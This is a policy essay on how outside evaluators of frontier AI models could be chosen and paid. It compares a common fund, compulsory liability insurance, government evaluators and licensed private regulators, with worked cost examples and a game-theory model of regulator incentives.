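Nobody has published a comparison of evaluators' fees with their scores on tests that use planted faults. The tests so far involved researchers, a government institute's team and an AI agent, and none of them charged a client.

A useful comparison would need each evaluator's rates of missed faults and false alarms on a common set of models, with enough models to separate skill from luck. If one evaluator finds 50% of planted faults and another finds 35%, each would have to examine about 170 faulty models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the UK institute's initial pace of 32 person-hours per model, each evaluator would need nearly three years of one person's work, which would cost about $2.2 million at $400 an hour. Having both evaluators examine the same models would somewhat reduce the number of models needed.

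Researchers would also need to know the fee and hours for each job, the size and difficulty of the system, any other services the client bought, and whether the client hired the evaluator again. Before publishing any scores, they would have to ask buyers which evaluators they trust, to separate reputation from accuracy.

There may be too few evaluators of frontier models for this to work. Detecting a link between pay and accuracy as strong as the one estimated in Gujarat, with equally noisy data, would take roughly 130 evaluators instead of 17, and the AI Evaluator Forum has about a dozen members. Certifiers of ordinary business software are a more realistic group to study. For frontier evaluators, researchers could record fees and contracts for a few years before and after someone publishes accuracy scores, and see whether clients start paying the more accurate evaluators more or stop hiring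 them. This would require contracts that let evaluators disclose their fees.

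## Proposals to change who chooses and pays the evaluator

The six companies that signed the White House accord have each agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation.

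Most proposals would let a common fund, an insurer or a government choose the evaluator. Another proposal would leave the choice with the developer but require the evaluator to hold a government licence.

| Design | Source of the money | Who chooses the evaluator | Who gets the report | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | Developers' contributions | The fund | Not settled | Developers gain control of the fund or stop paying |
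| Compulsory insurance | The developer's premium | The insurer | The insurer, with disclosures to regulators | Insurers ignore harm they will never pay for |
| Government | Taxes or a levy | A public body | The public body | Too few skilled staff, or political interference |
| Licensed market | The developer's fee | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer and the government | Evaluators compete by being lenient |

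### A common fund

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie set out the common-fund plan in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. They modeled it on the German inspection association TÜV. After a steam boiler explosion at a brewery killed someone in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded what became the first TÜV to inspect and insure boilers.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. Each leading company might then contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that spending at $19 billion to $100 billion per company, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare this with what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Philanthropies could also contribute.

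An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide which evaluators qualify, then choose and pay them. Evaluators would need good security and a record of finding weaknesses in AI systems. They would have to stop evaluating the same company after a set period, and they would have a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie do not specify who would receive the evaluation reports or whether a developer could keep one private.

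A simple example suggests that the proposed rate is more than enough. Suppose the fund buys one audit a year for each of the six accord companies, at $1 million each. That is the lower bound Brundage and colleagues gave for an audit that covers a company's practices as well as its systems. The fund also pays other evaluators to repeat a fifth of the work, and spends 10% on administration:

| Item | Yearly cost |
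|---|---|
| Six audits | $6.00 million |
| Back-checks | $1.20 million |
| Administration | $0.72 million |
| Total | $7.92 million |
| Equal share for each company | $1.32 million |

If each audit cost $5 million, the total would be $39.6 million. The plan would raise at least $60 million from six companies, so it could pay for the most thorough audits anyone has proposed. Finding people to do them would be harder. At $300,000 a person, $60 million would employ 200 people, eight times METR's technical staff, so the fund would probably have to spend its first few years training evaluators.

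Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the levy. A developer that rents its computing power may have little capital spending, so the levy would have to count rent as well. If one company spends $100 billion while five others spend $20 billion each, the largest supplies half the fund's income. The fund would then depend on that company, even though no evaluator would do so directly. Charging all six companies equally would reduce the largest company's share to 17%, but smaller developers would pay more in proportion to their size.

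### Who controls the fund

Koivula and Tlaie cite an existing fund as a precedent for independent management. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes it as an initiative of more than $10 million, established in October 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first. But Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, an industry body, has managed the fund directly since then.

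An industry body ended up in charge of the AI Safety Fund without anyone having to plan it. The change matters less than it would for a fund that audited its own contributors, because this fund supports research. A fund for audits would need a rule, written in advance, about who takes over if its administrator leaves.

Developers could also influence the fund without choosing any evaluators. Industry would help write the plan's list of approved evaluation methods. If the list left out the tests most likely to embarrass a developer, even a scrupulous evaluator might never run them. Assigning several evaluators to each company would offer partial protection. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to let evaluators explain where they disagree with one another, and a fund could make this a condition of every contract.

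A voluntary fund is fragile because any contributor can leave after a bad report. Asking contributors to pay three years in advance would help, though a company could still decline to renew. A compulsory levy prevents companies from leaving but depends on politicians, and the budget cuts at the American audit inspector show that a levy can shrink while the companies under inspection remain just as large.

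Philanthropic money brings a different political risk. Curi reported that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism. If the same philanthropies helped finance the fund, a hostile government could dismiss it as partisan, and a company that wanted to leave would have a plausible excuse.

The fund would not solve the problem of access either. Koivula and Tlaie suggest secure testing environments to protect developers' secrets, but companies would still have to promise access as well as money.

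### An insurer that pays for its mistakes

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed in AI Frontiers in July 2026 that frontier developers be required to buy liability insurance. The insurer would either assess the developer itself or hire an independent evaluator to do so. The developer would still fund the assessment indirectly, but the evaluator would answer to the insurer, which loses money if the assessment is wrong.

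Suppose Bellwick and a careless competitor both want cover for a $50 million claim. Each year Bellwick has a 1% chance of causing one and the competitor has a 5% chance, so their expected annual costs are $500,000 and $2.5 million. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge each about $1.5 million to break even. A rival insurer could pay Harrow $240,000 to examine Bellwick, then offer it cover for $740,000. Bellwick would switch, leaving the first insurer with the competitor, whose expected claims exceed its premium by $1 million. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a customer's risk, so neither insurer wants Harrow to overstate a company's safety.

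An insurer also has money at stake for as long as the policy runs, so it has a reason to keep monitoring and can make further cover conditional on repairs. Weil points out that fire insurers had to pay when faulty wiring burned buildings down, so in 1894 they backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, the American product certifier. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks the arrangement still works because the people a product might hurt are usually the ones who buy it. Frontier AI often puts people other than its customers at risk, so customers have less reason to insist on a strict test.

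An Institute for Law & AI article, written by someone who works for AIUC, adds that an insurer may value prevention more than its customers do. Making a house fire-resistant also protects the houses next door, so the owner gets only part of the benefit, while an insurer that covers the whole street gets nearly all of it. The analogy applies to AI only if one insurer covers most of the companies that a failure would harm.

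Under Weil's proposal, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, without judging any model. Avoiding that judgment is a bit optimistic, because setting the minimum requires some idea of how much damage a model could do. The scheme also depends on the law holding developers liable. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that California's 2025 law on frontier AI, unlike a bill the governor vetoed a year earlier, does not focus on making companies liable for harm.

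### Losses too large to insure

An insurer can't lose more than its capital. Suppose an insurer with $5 billion of capital covers a developer that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is at most $5 million a year. It therefore has almost no reason to pay for an evaluation that could prevent the disaster.

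Weil accepts this and claims only that insurance suits harms that private capital can cover. For the rest, the proposal would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of risks that premiums don't reflect. Courts could also award punitive damages after near misses, based on the catastrophe that nearly happened.

Weil would also consider making all frontier developers share the cost when one of them causes a catastrophe. American nuclear law has a similar rule for an accident at any licensed reactor. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that this would give companies a reason to monitor one another, and that they might set up their own joint insurer, as many large American law firms have.

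*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Rajiv Dattani of AIUC, proposes a mutual insurer for AI that would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Its members would understand the technology and pay for one another's mistakes, which should make them strict with a reckless member. They would have less reason to be strict about a practice they all found profitable.

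Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside investors. As AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains, a separate legal entity holds this money in safe assets, and the developer pays the investors a regular return. If a defined catastrophe happens, the money goes towards the losses. Because the money is set aside from the start, payment doesn't depend on an insurer's finances, but the amount is limited to what investors will risk.

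Trout (2024) proposed that the government cover AI disasters itself and charge developers according to their risk. The government could then encourage safety through the price, without an insurer in between. But it would need the expertise to set that price, and Trout concedes that governments could not pay for an existential disaster either.

Weil's last reply is that the same precautions often reduce both kinds of risk. Better containment, for example, would help prevent an ordinary security breach as well as a catastrophe. This is convincing for containment and protection against theft, but less so for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a developer could settle every small claim about its chatbot without reducing that danger.

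### Thin data and cheap policies

Insurers have little history to use in pricing AI risks. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they can't see which models their customers use, how customers govern those models, or whether the safeguards customers describe exist. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

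Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches, cyberattacks and nuclear reactors before they had much data. Insurers can charge more when the evidence is poor, which gives a developer a reason to give evaluators access. Policies can last a year, with a new assessment whenever the developer starts a major training run or releases a model's weights.

But cyber insurance also provides some evidence against the proposal. CSIS reports that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Insurers sold policies anyway, so they may be willing to cover a new risk without inspecting it. A legal duty to inspect would help, but someone would have to check the inspections.

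Competition on price can also reward the insurer that most underestimates the claims. Suppose a developer's expected claims are $2 million a year, and three insurers estimate them independently. Each insurer is equally likely to be $500,000 too low, correct, or $500,000 too high, and quotes its estimate as the premium. The lowest quote will be too low 70% of the time, and on average it will be $333,000 below the true cost. The same selection effect raises a bond's rating when its issuer can get three ratings and publish only the best.

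Unlike a rating agency, the insurer eventually pays for its error. But if the chance of a claim is 2% each year, the insurer has an 82% chance of paying nothing for ten years. A manager whose bonus depended on this year's profit might be willing to underprice the policy. Weil acknowledges that bearing risk is not sufficient, and would also require insurers to hold enough capital and developers to pay part of each loss.

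### Harm that produces no claim

Bellwick's system might leak 50 patient records a year, with each leak causing $100,000 of harm, while only two patients find out and claim. The total harm would be $5 million, but the insurer would pay only $200,000. A $1 million safeguard that halved the number of leaks would spare patients $2.5 million of harm but save the insurer only $100,000, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it. The insurer might also prefer that Harrow's report stay private so that fewer patients learned they could sue.

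The public oversight Weil proposes for unpriced risks could cover some of this harm, but the essay deals mainly with disasters and doesn't explain how regulators would discover small, hidden injuries. Compulsory insurance is probably a good way to pay for evaluations of expensive, visible accidents, but someone without a stake in the number of claims would have to look for smaller or hidden harms.

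### Government evaluators

Governments do some safety testing themselves and leave the rest to private firms. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine regimes, mostly American, to see how governments divide this work. The cases included aircraft safety, cybersecurity at nuclear power stations, medical software, radio equipment and company accounts.

The study scored each industry on how severe and uncertain its risks were, how hard it was to audit, how sensitive the information was, and how concentrated the market was. Public bodies were most involved where these scores were high, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Private auditors did most of the auditing of radio equipment and company accounts, where there are many audits and mistakes are less likely to cause deaths.

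Stein and colleagues concluded from this pattern that an auditor chosen by the company is suitable only when people understand the risks well and the tests are standardised. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in dangerous-capability tests that require inside access to a model. Private evaluators under public supervision could handle most checks of a company's governance and security, and standard tests that need only ordinary access.

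This would take hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU, including up to a dozen people to gather evidence on a single threat. The estimate is rough because it scales other regulators' staffing to an AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, and the industry has grown a great deal since. The comparison also describes government practice in only nine cases and doesn't measure how accurate the audits were, so it can't show that public auditors find more faults.

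A government that can't hire hundreds of specialists could assign private evaluators instead, as Gujarat did, and limit their consulting work for the companies they assess. The evaluators would then earn future work by satisfying the public body that assigns them.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission choose and pay the evaluator for general-purpose models. The Commission selects a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can alert the Commission's AI Office to a model that may pose a serious risk. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, including panel members, to do it. It can also fine a developer that refuses access. Unlike METR at OpenAI, these experts don't need the developer's invitation, but the Commission has to open the evaluation, and it may be reluctant to if a powerful company or a foreign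 government objects.

Bak-Coleman notes that the recently popular idea of placing evaluators inside AI companies borrows from the use of resident inspectors at nuclear plants, who in the United States work for the federal regulator.

### PIP and the certifiers manufacturers choose

For many physical products, the EU relies on private certifiers known as notified bodies. A national authority approves them, and the manufacturer picks one and pays it. The AI Act uses the same system for AI in products that already need a certifier, such as many medical devices, and for some biometric systems. Most developers of other high-risk systems do their own assessments.

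Under the Act, a notified body must be independent of the developer, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It can't sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement. The main rule about fees is that smaller companies should pay less. The developer can choose any notified body, except that a public authority must assess certain biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions.

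This system can fail badly, as it did with Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, which belongs to the German inspection tradition that Koivula and Tlaie admire. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never tested an implant or examined the company's business records. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

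A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed which silicone it was buying. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that the rules then in force did not impose a general duty on notified bodies to make surprise visits, test products or read business records. They had to do more only if they had evidence that something might be wrong.

It is hard to know how much the fee contributed to this. PIP deliberately hid the industrial silicone, and an evaluator on a government salary who gave the same notice and asked for the same documents would probably have missed it too. But manufacturers had no reason to prefer a certifier that did more than the law required. Later EU rules required notified bodies to visit medical device manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to publish their standard fees. A comparable check on an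 AI company might test the model customers are using that day instead of one the developer has prepared for the evaluator.

### The case for letting developers choose

Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a system called regulatory markets. The government would set safety targets, license private regulators, and require developers to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would compete for developers' business, and the government would hold them to the targets. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, would apply a similar idea to the largest developers.

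Dean Ball (2025) proposed voluntary certification by a government-authorised body, with developers who opt in getting protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813.

Both proposals start from the fact that governments understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that a rule can be out of date before it takes effect. A private evaluator can change its tests in a week. It can also win business from rivals by finding a cheaper or more accurate method, whereas an evaluator that is assigned its work has little reason to improve. Developers also have legitimate reasons to reject an evaluator that is slow, leaks their secrets or keeps raising false alarms.

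Licensing is supposed to stop AI developers from choosing an evaluator merely because it is lenient. Suppose the evaluator Harrow earns $1 million of profit a year from its licence, which makes the licence worth about $10 million at a discount rate of 10%. If going easy on the developer Bellwick is worth $40,000 to Harrow, it should refuse whenever the chance of losing its licence exceeds 0.4%. The government would only need to catch and punish a small share of bad evaluators, without choosing evaluators itself or knowing how to run every test.

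An article in Fortune (2026) argues that steady demand for licensed verifiers would attract engineers and security researchers, building expertise outside the labs that insurers could use to price risk. On this view, a market that developers pay for could help create the experts whom a fund, an insurer or a government would need.

Checking a sample of evaluations takes far fewer people than doing them all, so Weil overstates the point in objecting that a government able to recognise a bad evaluation would have the expertise to do evaluations itself. But a government might hesitate to close one of only a handful of evaluators. If it revoked the licence in one in 20 of the cases it caught, it would have to catch 8% of lenient reports to deter Harrow, compared with 0.4% if it always revoked the licence.

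The protection from lawsuits that Ball proposes would make a lenient certificate more valuable, as the early version of SB 813 would have. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

### Paying private regulators to stay alert

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how government payments might affect a regulatory market. In the model, each private regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests. In the main example, good tests cost a regulator one unit of profit and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a regulator that doesn't invest catches none.

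AI companies compete in pairs to bring a new system to market, and they decide whether to be careful after seeing what the regulator has done. A company that skips safety works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. If a regulator catches it, the regulator slows it to half the speed of a safe company. Over time, companies and regulators copy the strategies that have been most profitable.

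The model compares two ways for the government to pay regulators. A "bounty" pays 1.2 units only when a regulator catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment gives it 1.2 units anyway, but takes them back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. If companies behave safely only when they face a good regulator, the regulator's profit is:

| Payment | Invests in good tests | Doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|
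| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because it pays a regulator only for catching unsafe companies. When the regulator's tests are good, companies become careful, so it catches nobody and earns nothing to cover its costs. It then stops investing in testing, and companies become unsafe again. The vigilant payment instead rewards the regulator for deterring unsafe behavior, even when there is nothing to catch.

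Bounties can also tempt a regulator to exaggerate faults. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system could have the same effect if regulators won work mainly by catching violators. An evaluator whose reputation depends on finding alarming faults could lose work when developers become safer.

The vigilant payment doesn't work perfectly in the model. When every company is careful, regulators can save money by cutting their tests, and unsafe companies then return. If companies take risks whatever the regulator does, the payment is too small to make good tests worthwhile for regulators. A larger payment would help, but it would also keep regulators strict in cases where, in the model, faster development is worth the risk.

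Bova and colleagues found that a government regulator with equally good tests would deter more dangerous behaviour than a market of private regulators, but would also slow companies much more often when the risks were low. Private regulators cause less of this unnecessary delay because they stop investing where they can't change what companies do. This advantage matters less if an AI disaster would do great harm to outsiders, since the harm from being too strict is then small by comparison.

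The model leaves out the main worry of critics of developer choice, because it pairs companies with regulators and does not include the option of paying more for a lenient one. Bova and colleagues expect that companies would do this if the market set the price. The model also assumes that the government always finds out when a regulator has missed an unsafe company.

Relaxing that last assumption makes a large difference. Let *g* be the payment and *q* the chance that the government discovers a miss. A regulator that invests earns *g* − 1, and one that doesn't invest expects to keep *g*(1 − *q*). Investing is more profitable when:

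q > 1/g

The government would have to discover more than 83% of the misses with a payment of 1.2, and more than 20% with a payment of 5. If companies also paid a lenient regulator half a unit extra, the condition would become *q* > 1.5/*g*. A payment of 1.2 would then fail even if the government discovered every miss, and a payment of 5 would require it to discover more than 30%.
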